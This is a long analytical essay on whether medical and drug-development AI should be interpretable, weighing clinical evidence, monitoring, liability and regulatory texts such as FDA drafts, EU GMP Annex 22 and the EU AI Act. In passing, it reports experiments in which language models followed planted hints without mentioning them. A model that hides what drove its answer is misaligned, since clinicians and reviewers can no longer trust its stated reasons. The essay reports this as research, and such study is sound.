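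Durán and Jongsma also argue that explaining a black box only moves the problem to a second algorithm, which is just as opaque. This is a reasonable objection to SHAP or a heatmap, but it doesn't apply to a scorecard, because the doctor reads the same formula that produced the score. They first say that their account doesn't require transparency, but later call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that an algorithm is reliable.

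Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, objects that the definition sets a low bar, since a model could count as reliable just by being slightly better than a poor predecessor. Grote also points out that good overall performance doesn't guarantee a reliable result for an individual. Suppose dose-AI gives the right dose to 950 of 1,000 patients, but to only 24 of the 40 who have kidney failure. Its accuracy is then 60% for that group and 96% for everyone else. A hospital would find the problem if it thought to test that group separately. If dose-AI were a readable formula, a pharmacist could notice, before any patient received a dose, that it had no term for kidney function.

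Durán and Jongsma accept that a reliable prediction doesn't determine what a doctor should do. If an algorithm detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups would say they were putting safety first, and an interpretable model couldn't settle their disagreement either.

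### Explanations that reassure too much

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that current explanations are a poor basis for trusting a prediction about one patient. As Cinà and colleagues summarize their view, explanations can be useful for studying a model's general behavior, but in a single case users often can't tell whether the explanation is sensible and rely on unwarranted intuition. In a 2020 talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi had suggested that developers use explanations to audit models, and that doctors instead learn when a model is likely to be wrong, for example because its training data came from a different population. The experiments with clinicians mostly support this position, since explanations rarely helped people reject wrong advice.

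Babic, Gerke and colleagues make a similar argument in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), but distinguish readable models from post hoc explanations. They say post hoc explanations produce "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the black box works. They think accuracy matters more than understanding for a neural network that detects more than 15 kinds of irregular heartbeat. But they would use a readable model to decide which patients get a limited number of dialysis machines, even if it were less accurate, so that the rules are clear in advance. Shah also thinks the law should require explanations when software automatically denies people things such as loans, bail or places in health care programs.

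Diagnosis and allocation can be hard to separate in practice. A hospital might buy a black-box model to estimate the risk of death from pneumonia, then start using its scores to decide who gets the last intensive care bed. By the standard Babic and colleagues set for dialysis, the hospital should then switch to an interpretable model, even though the software hasn't changed.

Babic and colleagues also suggest letting users vary the inputs and see how the output changes. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, such as "with a urea of 5, the predicted risk would be 12%". So they accept exact answers to narrow questions about a black box, although they reject summaries of how it works.

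### Use by clinicians and liability

Hatherley and colleagues argue that a more accurate model may not lead to better care, because the result also depends on what clinicians do with it. Suppose doctors are right 75% of the time on their own, and follow a model's advice equally often whether it is right or wrong. If they follow a black box that is 90% accurate in 60% of cases, their overall accuracy is

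0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 84%

If they follow a readable model that is 87% accurate in 85% of cases, it is

0.85 × 0.87 + 0.15 × 0.75 = 85%

The less accurate model gives slightly better results. Hatherley and colleagues therefore say a blanket preference for accuracy can also be a lethal prejudice, though they don't reject black boxes altogether.

Their argument depends on clinicians making better use of readable models, and the evidence for this is mixed. Employees at the fashion company followed advice more often when they couldn't interpret the model. Hatherley and colleagues cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results. People do this more when they perceive the algorithm as opaque. But a plausible, unfaithful explanation could also make a black box seem less opaque, so this research only weakly supports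 using models that people can read.

Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, argue that interpretability affects who is responsible for a mistake. They imagine a model that mistakes COVID-19 for a cold, so a doctor sends home a patient who needs a ventilator. A doctor who fully understood the model's faulty reasoning would be more to blame than one who used a black box. This shows that interpretability matters for liability, but not that it makes patients safer. A doctor worried about being sued might even prefer the black box.

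Yoon and colleagues also discuss a 2018 court case about a woman who died after her doctor prescribed two weight-loss drugs that were medically unsuitable for her but had been recommended by decision-support software. A medical expert said that the doctor had failed to act as a learned intermediary, someone who uses professional judgment to protect patients from potentially harmful products. The court initially ruled for the doctor and the software company because it thought the expert didn't know enough about programming, but an appeal succeeded. The doctor could have caught this mistake by checking the prescription, without knowing how the software worked. A predicted risk of death is much harder to check independently, so a doctor who is expected to judge it has a greater need to see what it was based on.

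### Where the drug analogy breaks down

Grote thinks London's comparison with drugs overlooks an important difference. If a trial includes all the relevant groups of patients, doctors elsewhere can often expect a drug to have a similar effect, but a model's performance can change between two hospitals in the same city because its inputs depend on local equipment, record-keeping and patients. A model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but at a hospital in Thailand it couldn't grade many of the photographs because the lighting was poor. Durán and Jongsma similarly note that IBM's Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen.

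Drugs are not perfectly predictable either. Cinà and colleagues point out that trial populations are often unrepresentative and that results can quickly become outdated. An antibiotic, for example, can stop working because bacteria have become resistant. Doctors can detect this by testing samples from patients, without knowing how the drug works. Drugs and models therefore differ partly in degree, but a model has more ways to fail, and a new scanner or record system can change its inputs overnight. This is a good reason to keep testing a model after its trial. It may also be a reason to use a readable model, depending on what the tests would miss.

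Grote's best example is a 2021 study by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee of models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The models were highly accurate, but many relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of patients' shoulders. More tests at the same hospitals might never have exposed this, and tests elsewhere would do so only if those hospitals labeled their images or positioned patients differently. Someone who knew which features the models relied on could foresee that they might fail at such hospitals.

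Grote accepts that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work well in new places. Developers could instead train a model on larger and more varied data, or remove misleading signals. Grote doubts that either would be enough in medicine, where datasets are often small and there are too many possible confounders to remove.

Grote prefers partly interpretable models, such as a neural network that compares lesions in mammograms with learned examples. Its AUROC was about 0.07 below the radiologists' 0.91, and Grote says it is unclear how the model compares with an unrestricted neural network. Partly interpretable models may be more stable across hospitals, but their structure doesn't guarantee it.

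### Whether monitoring is enough

A hospital can monitor a model's results without understanding how the model works, but detecting a decline in accuracy this way can be slow. Suppose a hospital screens 200 people a week, 1% of whom have the disease, and the model's sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.80. The hospital would need about 70 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at a 5% significance level. At two cases a week, this would take about eight months, during which the model would miss about seven more people than if its sensitivity had stayed at 0.90. The hospital would also have to find out about the missed cases, some of which might be discovered only when the patients became seriously ill.

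Monitoring the inputs is faster because nobody has to wait for outcomes. In the Thai hospital, the number of ungradable photographs was an obvious warning that staff could see without knowing the model's predictors. Subtler changes are harder to interpret. If a hospital checks 300 inputs every month with a 5% false alarm rate for each, about 15 will trigger an alarm even when nothing has changed. A five-item scorecard has only five inputs to watch, and its weights show how much a change in each one matters.

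Developers can get some of this information from a black box by experimenting on it. Grote describes a 2019 study in which Tomašev and colleagues built a neural network to predict acute kidney injury, then set the weights of individual variables to zero to see how the predictions changed. Grote calls this a useful check but doubts that it can guarantee stable performance with so many variables.

Outside researchers can also find serious faults by auditing a model they cannot see inside. Yoon and colleagues describe how Obermeyer and colleagues used large, detailed datasets to discover that a secret insurance algorithm, applied to millions of Americans each year, was biased against Black patients. Yoon and colleagues argue that access to the algorithm's reasoning would have made the work much easier, which is plausible. Few hospitals have the data or staff for such a thorough audit.

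### When the laboratory can check each answer

Shah compares medical models to weather forecasts, which people use without asking how they work. Anyone can check the next day whether it rained, and some predictions in drug discovery are similarly easy to check. Suppose a team uses an AI model to design new proteins, and 11% of them bind their targets. Laboratory tests show which ones do, so the team can identify the failures even if the explanation for a design is wrong.

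When checking is this direct, interpretability mainly reduces the number of tests needed. At a success rate of 11%, a team needs to test about 91 designs to find ten that bind. If explanations helped the team discard bad designs and raised the rate to 15%, it would need to test about 67. Saving 24 tests might not justify much effort if each is a simple binding assay, but it would matter much more if each were a long animal study. A binding assay also can't show whether a protein that binds its target is toxic or has a useful effect in patients.

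Some errors take years to appear, and others may never come to light:

| Prediction | How people find out that it was wrong |
|---|---|
| A designed protein binds its target | A laboratory tests the protein |
| A heart tracing shows an irregular rhythm | A specialist reads the tracing again |
| A person will have a heart attack within ten years | Someone follows the person for ten years |
| A molecule is not worth making | Nobody finds out, unless the team makes it anyway |

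A hospital can use old records to test a model that predicts ten-year risk, but treatment may have changed since then. Shah notes that a widely used heart-risk formula only multiplies and adds, and that some of its inputs, such as cholesterol and blood pressure, are known causes of heart disease. A doctor can check both points today, and can also see which causes to treat.

A team could test a random sample of the rejected molecules. Suppose it makes 100 of the 4,970 rejects and none is active. The true share of active molecules could still be as high as about 3%, or roughly 150 molecules. Making the extra 100 might also cost more than making the 30 that the team originally wanted. Having a chemist read the reasons for the rejections would be cheaper, provided that those reasons are faithful to the model.

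Hospitals can give extra tests to a random sample of patients whom a model calls low-risk, but they can't send home patients it calls high-risk to see whether they survive. Some of the model's mistakes will therefore stay hidden, however long hospitals monitor it.

### What would settle the disagreement

The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Grote praises London for insisting that trials should measure patients' health as well as accuracy. Cinà and colleagues, who defend explanations, say hospitals should test every model thoroughly and can decide separately whether it needs to be explainable. They think a tool for reconstructing images might not need explanations, while one that predicts complications might. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) also warn in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* that a persuasive explanation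 may provide little evidence that a prediction is reliable.

London's position requires trials that often don't take place. Babic and colleagues reported in 2021 that most AI devices cleared in the United States had qualified as substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, usually without a clinical trial. A hospital that buys such a device can't defend the device's lack of interpretability by pointing to proven benefits for patients.

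Most of the remaining disagreement is about facts that a hospital can measure for a particular model, such as how much accuracy the best readable alternative would lose and how well its own clinicians perform with each. Grote expects readable models to hold up better in new places, which is harder for a single hospital to test. Researchers could train a readable model and a black box on the same hospital's data, let experts correct the readable one, and then run both unchanged at ten other hospitals for a year. If the black box's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.80 and the readable model's only from 0.84 to 0.83, the readable model would be the better choice for those hospitals, even though it scored lower at the original hospital. If both fell by the same amount, London's case for the black box would be much stronger, at least for tasks where mistakes are discovered quickly.

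## What regulators and proposed standards ask for

Regulators mostly ask companies to describe how they built a model and to show that it works for its intended use. Some also ask for the reasons behind individual outputs, but none of the main American and European documents sets a test of whether those reasons reflect how the model produced the output. As of December 2026, most of these documents are drafts, voluntary principles or laws whose relevant parts do not apply yet. The main exception is a US law on software that advises clinicians.

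### The FDA's draft on drug applications

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to approve a drug largely from evidence that the company submits, and some of that evidence now comes from AI. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* mentions more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023. In *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft from January of that year, the FDA proposes seven steps for companies that want to rely on a model:

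1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, including any other evidence that will bear on the question.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish that the model's outputs are credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

Model risk depends on influence and consequence. Influence is how much the answer relies on the model compared with other evidence, and consequence is how serious a wrong decision would be. The FDA combines them in a matrix instead of multiplying numbers, so the company and the agency have to judge how high each one is. The draft includes two examples:

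| What the model decides | Influence | Consequence | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which trial participants can go home after a dose that may cause a life-threatening reaction | High, because nothing else decides | High | High |
| Whether vials of an injected drug contain the right volume | Low, because staff also measure a sample from each batch | High | Medium |

A company can lower a model's influence by adding other evidence, such as the measured sample in the vial example. This doesn't lower the consequence, which the FDA judges without regard to how the company uses the model. The agency may ask for very little information about a low-risk model, but for everything on its list and additional information about a high-risk one.

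The list includes "an explanation of each model", by which the FDA means a description of the model's inputs, outputs, architecture, features and parameters, and of how the developers selected the features. The company should also explain why it chose that type of model. The FDA names no attribution method and does not ask why the model made any particular prediction. This description would give a reviewer the whole formula for a scorecard, but a company could supply every item for a neural network with 50 million parameters and the reviewer still wouldn't know why the model had sent a particular participant home.

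The FDA acknowledges that complex models' reasoning may be hard to understand. It therefore asks for "methodological transparency", a detailed account of how the company developed the model. Most of the other evidence it asks for concerns performance. The company should test the model on independent data, report every performance estimate with a confidence interval and describe how well the test data match the planned use. If a person will act on the output, the test should measure how well the person and the model perform together. This emphasis on performance is close to London's view that good tests matter more than explanations.

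The draft does not cover drug discovery, so a company that uses a toxicity model to decide which 30 of 5,000 molecules to make needs no credibility plan. If the company later cites the same model as a reason to do fewer animal studies, the draft applies. The exclusion is reasonable for patient safety, since a molecule still has to pass laboratory and animal tests before anyone takes it. But no regulator will ask why the model ranked the other 4,970 molecules too low to make.

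The document still appears to be a draft. The FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents* lists new drug guidance up to October 20, 2026, and does not include a final version. RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions and more* lists AI among the 14 topics on the drug center's agenda, but the timing is uncertain. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the FDA has lost both its commissioner and its chief AI officer, although the acting commissioner says AI remains a top priority. Under an executive order, the FDA (2026) now writes "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so a final version may have a different title. The final version would still be a recommendation, and companies could take another approach that met the law.

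### The joint principles of January 2026

The FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published ten short principles in January 2026. EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) covers AI that produces or analyzes evidence in laboratory and animal studies, clinical trials, manufacturing and monitoring after approval.

Two of the principles mention explanations. Under Principle 7, developers should consider "interpretability, explainability, and predictive performance" when building a model. Under Principle 10, users and patients should receive plain-language information, including the model's limitations and its "interpretability or explainability". A company could probably satisfy both with a scorecard, or with a black box and a chart of SHAP values. The agencies don't say which the company should prefer if the scorecard is slightly less accurate.

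Principle 8 may do more for patients. It calls for companies to assess the complete system, including how people and the AI interact. This assessment could show that an explanation leads clinicians to accept more wrong outputs, which a description of the model could not show.

The principles are not binding. The law firm McGuireWoods, in *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development*, says they are "not formal industry guidance" but signal that guidance is coming.

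### A manufacturing rule that names SHAP and LIME

Companies that make medicines for the European Union must follow its rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP). On July 7, 2025, the European Commission opened a consultation on a new annex to these rules about AI. According to RAPS's *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI*, a group of EMA inspectors developed it with PIC/S, an international cooperation scheme for medicines inspectors. The proposed annex, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, would cover trained models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, such as a camera system that rejects cracked vials.

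The draft is much more specific about explanations than the FDA's. Under section 8, a company testing such a model should record which features contributed to each decision, such as a rejection. Where applicable, it should use methods "like feature attribution (e.g. SHAP values or LIME)" or heat maps to show the main factors. The company should review these features before it approves the test results, and the depth of the review should depend on the risk.

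These duties apply during testing. Once the system is running, the company has to monitor its performance and check that its inputs still resemble those it was tested on, but section 8 does not require an explanation each time it rejects a vial. An inspector investigating a bad batch a year later might therefore find explanations for the test vials but none for the vials in that batch.

A rule can require attributions without requiring them to be faithful. Suppose most of the cracked vials in the camera system's data came from one production line, where a lamp leaves a bright reflection on the glass, and the model relies on that reflection to identify cracked vials. A faithful heat map would highlight the reflection, and the reviewer would probably reject the model. A method that mainly traces edges, as Guided Backpropagation can, would outline the vial and any crack in it, which the reviewer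 might take as evidence that the model had found the crack. In that case, the company would have followed section 8 and approved a faulty model with more confidence than if it had produced no heat maps.

The draft also leaves important settings unspecified. SHAP values depend on the baseline, but the draft does not require the company to state or justify one. LIME's random sampling can give different weights for the same vial, which fits poorly with the draft's exclusion of models that can give different outputs for identical inputs. Fixing the random numbers in advance would make LIME's output repeatable, but it would not make the explanation more faithful to the model.

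Attributions are still worth asking for. The reviewer is looking for faults across many test cases, so a few misleading explanations do less harm. If the model relied on the reflection in 2% of its rejections and the heat maps were faithful, a reviewer who looked at the heat maps for 150 rejections would have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. The company can also test its suspicions directly by putting a reflection on sound vials and seeing whether the model rejects them.

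The requirement would be much stronger with a few additions to the test plan, which companies already have to write, with pass marks, before testing starts. The plan could include vials with a planted shortcut and set a minimum share of them in which the explanation must reveal the shortcut. A company could also avoid the dispute by using a readable model where the data allow. If a GAM uses temperature, pressure and mixing time to predict whether a batch will fail, each input's contribution is part of the calculation, so the company can record it without SHAP or LIME.

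Under the draft, companies should not use generative AI, including large language models, for critical manufacturing tasks. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, argues that section 8 would be hard to apply to these models even if they were allowed, because asking a model for its reasons only produces more output, and a plausible story "can be worse than no explanation". The experiments with planted hints support this, since language models followed the hints but rarely mentioned them. Drapeau is more optimistic about SHAP and LIME for simpler models.

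GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that EMA is reassessing its position on generative AI and arranged a workshop for June 30 and July 1, 2026, to discuss possible safeguards. According to Drapeau, the annex was still a draft on August 11, and EMA's inspectors planned to give the Commission a final text in the last quarter of the year. Companies would not have to comply until the Commission published it. But older manufacturing rules already apply to AI. Drapeau describes an FDA warning letter from April 2026 to a company that had used AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality staff.

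### When decision software escapes device regulation

In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device, which the FDA oversees. Since 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act has exempted some software that advises health professionals. The exemption is in force, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's final, though nonbinding, guidance on it. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript, contains the version of January 29, 2026, which replaced one issued on January 6. To be exempt, software must meet four criteria:

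1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns such as heart tracings.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as symptoms and lab results.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it.

The fourth criterion gives companies a legal reason to make their software understandable, but an explanation can't make up for failing another criterion. For example, a model that analyzes X-rays is still a device even if its output is clearly explained.

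The FDA also considers how urgent a decision is, because it thinks that clinicians making urgent decisions are unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that urgency increases automation bias. In one example, software estimates the risk of future heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules on this software if it meets the other conditions. If the software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA will regulate it as a device, even if it uses the same inputs and explains its results equally well.

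The FDA recommends that companies meet the fourth criterion by describing in plain language what the software is for, which inputs it needs, how they developed and tested it, and which patients the data came from. The software should also show when a patient's data has missing or unexpected values. The agency adds that clinicians benefit from understanding how the logic applied to that patient, for example by seeing which items in a guideline the patient met.

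It is less clear whether a black box can qualify. The FDA accepts machine learning as a possible basis for a recommendation, and it asks for adequate background information regardless of the software's complexity. A company could argue that a doctor who knows the inputs, the training data and the test results can review the basis for a recommendation without knowing how the model combined the inputs. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warns that the more of a "black box" the software is to clinicians, the greater the risk that the FDA will call it a device.

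For the pneumonia patient, the case for CURB65 would be strong because her doctor can check each point, while the case for the hospital's black box with 300 inputs would be weaker. But whether to admit her may also be an urgent decision, and the law firm Covington points out in *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) that the FDA has not settled when a decision counts as time-critical. Her doctor might easily check five points in an hour but need much longer to judge how a company validated 300 inputs.

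The exemption lets software that seems easy to review avoid FDA oversight as a device, so there may be no outside reviewer to check whether its explanations are faithful. The FDA says some developers may need usability tests to show that their software meets the fourth criterion, but such a test could show that doctors understand an explanation even if the explanation misdescribes the model. In most experiments, doctors given an explanation were also poor at rejecting wrong advice, so it is risky to assume that they will not rely on the software. The exemption is much safer for a scorecard, because its explanation cannot differ from its calculation.

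*AI Airlock Explainability Simulation Report*, a workshop report from the UK medicines regulator (MHRA), describes a device standard, BS/AAMI 34971:2023, that defines explainability as presenting the important factors behind a decision in a way people can understand. The standard recommends including the weight of each feature where possible. A scorecard's weights are fixed, but those given for a black box could vary with the attribution method and its baseline. The FDA is still working out its approach to generative AI devices. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the agency has asked for comments on a framework based on competency.

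### Transparency duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI in medical devices that need approval from an outside body, and systems that triage emergency patients. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its foreseeable risks and, where applicable, its performance for particular groups and any features that help explain its output. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can interpret the output and are aware of automation bias.

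Neither article requires a readable model or names an explanation method. The phrase "where applicable" also allows a system that gives no reasons for individual outputs, as long as users can interpret them in some other way. For example, a hospital might know that when a model predicts a 20% risk of death, about one in five of those patients dies. That would help a doctor interpret the number, but not work out whether a mistyped lab result had caused it.

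Article 86 of the EU AI Act comes closer to what a patient's family would want. If an organization uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that seriously affects someone, that person can ask for an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers uses that the Act lists, such as emergency triage, but does not cover a system merely because it is a medical device. A family might have a right to an explanation if a triage system influenced the decision to refuse a critical care bed, but not if a diagnostic device did. The hospital could also give a correct explanation without describing how the model calculated its output.

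The duties in Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

The Act will affect drug companies much less than hospitals and device makers. It exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research, which should cover many discovery models. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026), expects most uses of AI in a medicine's life cycle to fall outside the high-risk rules.

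### The TRUST tiers

Sanchez and Yu propose a standard for explanation methods. Their TRUST framework, published in November 2026, has five tiers, each supposed to require stronger independent evidence than the one before. The framework has no legal force.

1. Task-aligned foundations: the model predicts well, including for important subgroups, and the explanation is faithful to the model and useful to a particular person for a particular task.
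2. Rigorous epistemic grounding: independent experts review the explanations in a form they can check efficiently, preferably without knowing which ones are real and which are controls.
3. Unifying semantic understanding: similar inputs produce similar explanations, and people from different fields understand them in the same way. "Bias", for example, may mean a systematic error to a statistician and unfairness to a regulator.
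4. Scope transferability: the method works on dozens of varied tasks, including some with known answers.
5. Targeted prospective validation: the explanation suggests a new experiment or intervention, and the result confirms it.

The Queensland antibiotic tests would count mainly toward Tier 4, because chemists already knew the answers, and the tests' stability scores would count toward Tier 3.

Sanchez and Yu graded four methods. Iterative random forests produced the gene pairs in the heart study, and generative causal testing produced the stories for brain scans. CD-T traces a language model's output to the words and internal parts of the model that contributed to it. SPEX hides parts of a black box's input to find which ones matter in combination.

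| Tier | Iterative random forests | CD-T | SPEX | Generative causal testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundations | Robust | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 2. Expert review | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 3. Shared understanding | Robust | Partial | Unaddressed | Partial |
| 4. Transfer to other tasks | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 5. New experiments | Robust | Unaddressed | Unaddressed | Robust |

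No method is robust on every tier, and only four of the 20 grades are "Robust". CD-T and SPEX illustrate some reasons for the lower grades. Researchers used CD-T on a model that grades prostate cancer from pathology reports. Urologists found that CD-T highlighted words relevant to the diagnosis, but it describes the model in terms of internal circuits, which do not correspond to a doctor's reasons. SPEX finds combinations of words, but the human annotations used to check it were an ungrouped list, so the comparison could not show whether the combinations were right.

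The grades themselves are weaker evidence. Yu helped develop all four methods, and the framework grew out of work on iterative random forests, which received the best grades. Sanchez and Yu set no numerical cutoffs for "Robust" or "Partial". They write that SPEX falls short on Tier 4, but grade it "Partial" there. The heart-cell experiments support the Tier 5 grade better than the fruit-fly results, which only matched earlier findings.

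A high grade on one tier doesn't imply a high grade on the tiers below it. Generative causal testing is graded robust on Tier 5 but only partial on Tier 1, because it uses a language model to summarize what activates a brain region, and the summary may oversimplify. A high grade on Tier 5 therefore doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful.

The table leaves out SHAP, LIME and heat maps, the methods that Annex 22 names. If an independent group graded these methods using cutoffs fixed in advance, the results would be more useful to a manufacturer than the four grades published so far.

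### Choosing patients for a trial

A hypothetical trial shows how the FDA's risk assessment and the TRUST tiers would apply to the same model. A company is testing a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause severe bleeding. The company has 1,000 volunteers, about 50 of whom would bleed severely on the drug, and wants to use a black-box model to choose the 600 at lowest risk. In data from earlier trials, the model flagged 45 of the 50 patients who bled. If it does equally well here, about five of the 50 volunteers who would bleed will enter the trial, compared with about 30 if the company chose 600 at random.

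In the FDA's terms, the question of interest is which volunteers can safely take the drug. If the model alone decides, its influence is high. The consequence is also high, because a wrong answer could kill someone, so the model risk is high. The company could add a clotting test and a doctor's review for everyone the model accepts. If the decision depended mostly on these checks, the model's influence would be low and its risk medium, as with the vials. But if the checks caught three of the five, two people would still be in danger.

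The FDA would also want a confidence interval. With 45 of 50 cases detected, the 95% interval for sensitivity runs from about 79% to 96%, so the model might miss two to 11 of every 50 such cases. A larger test would narrow this range, and the agency might well require one for a high-risk model.

The FDA's list might not reveal a confounder. Suppose doctors in the earlier trials gave patients with a history of stomach ulcers a second drug to protect the stomach, and these patients bled less than average. A model trained on those trials would learn that a history of ulcers lowers the risk of bleeding, but patients in the new trial do not get the second drug. The company would list ulcer history among the model's features, but the draft does not require it to say whether each feature raises or lowers the risk. Test data from the earlier trials would support the model. A careful reviewer might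 still notice the problem, because the company has to explain how well those data match the new trial.

Under TRUST, the company would also provide evidence about its explanations. For Tier 1, it would report sensitivity separately for groups such as people over 75 or with kidney disease and, if it used SHAP, state the baseline for the SHAP values. It would also change inputs such as ulcer history and check that the predictions respond as the attributions suggest. For Tier 2, it could show blood specialists a mixture of real explanations and explanations from a model trained on scrambled outcomes. If the specialists could not tell them apart, their approval would be weak evidence that the real explanations were sound. The specialists would also have a good chance of noticing that ulcers appeared to protect people.

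For Tier 3, the company would have to retrain the model on resampled data. If the main reason for rejecting a volunteer switches between hemoglobin and hematocrit, two closely related blood measurements, from one retrained model to the next, the company should report them as a group. For Tier 4, it could test the method at hospitals with different laboratories and on simulated patients whose bleeding follows a known rule, but this would be far fewer than the dozens of tasks the tier calls for.

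A scorecard would establish faithfulness in Tier 1 without a separate test, since the points it shows are the ones it uses to calculate its result. The company would still need the specialists, because a scorecard trained on the same data could also give ulcers a negative score.

Tier 5 is the hardest to meet, because the company can't test the explanation by giving the drug to people it believes will bleed. To test one reason for the model's choices, it could add the drug to blood samples from volunteers with low and normal platelet counts and see whether clotting slows more in the low-platelet samples, as the explanation predicts. It could also record its predictions for the 600 participants before the trial and compare them with what happens. About 355 of the 400 rejected volunteers could have taken the drug without severe bleeding, but the trial wouldn't show which ones.
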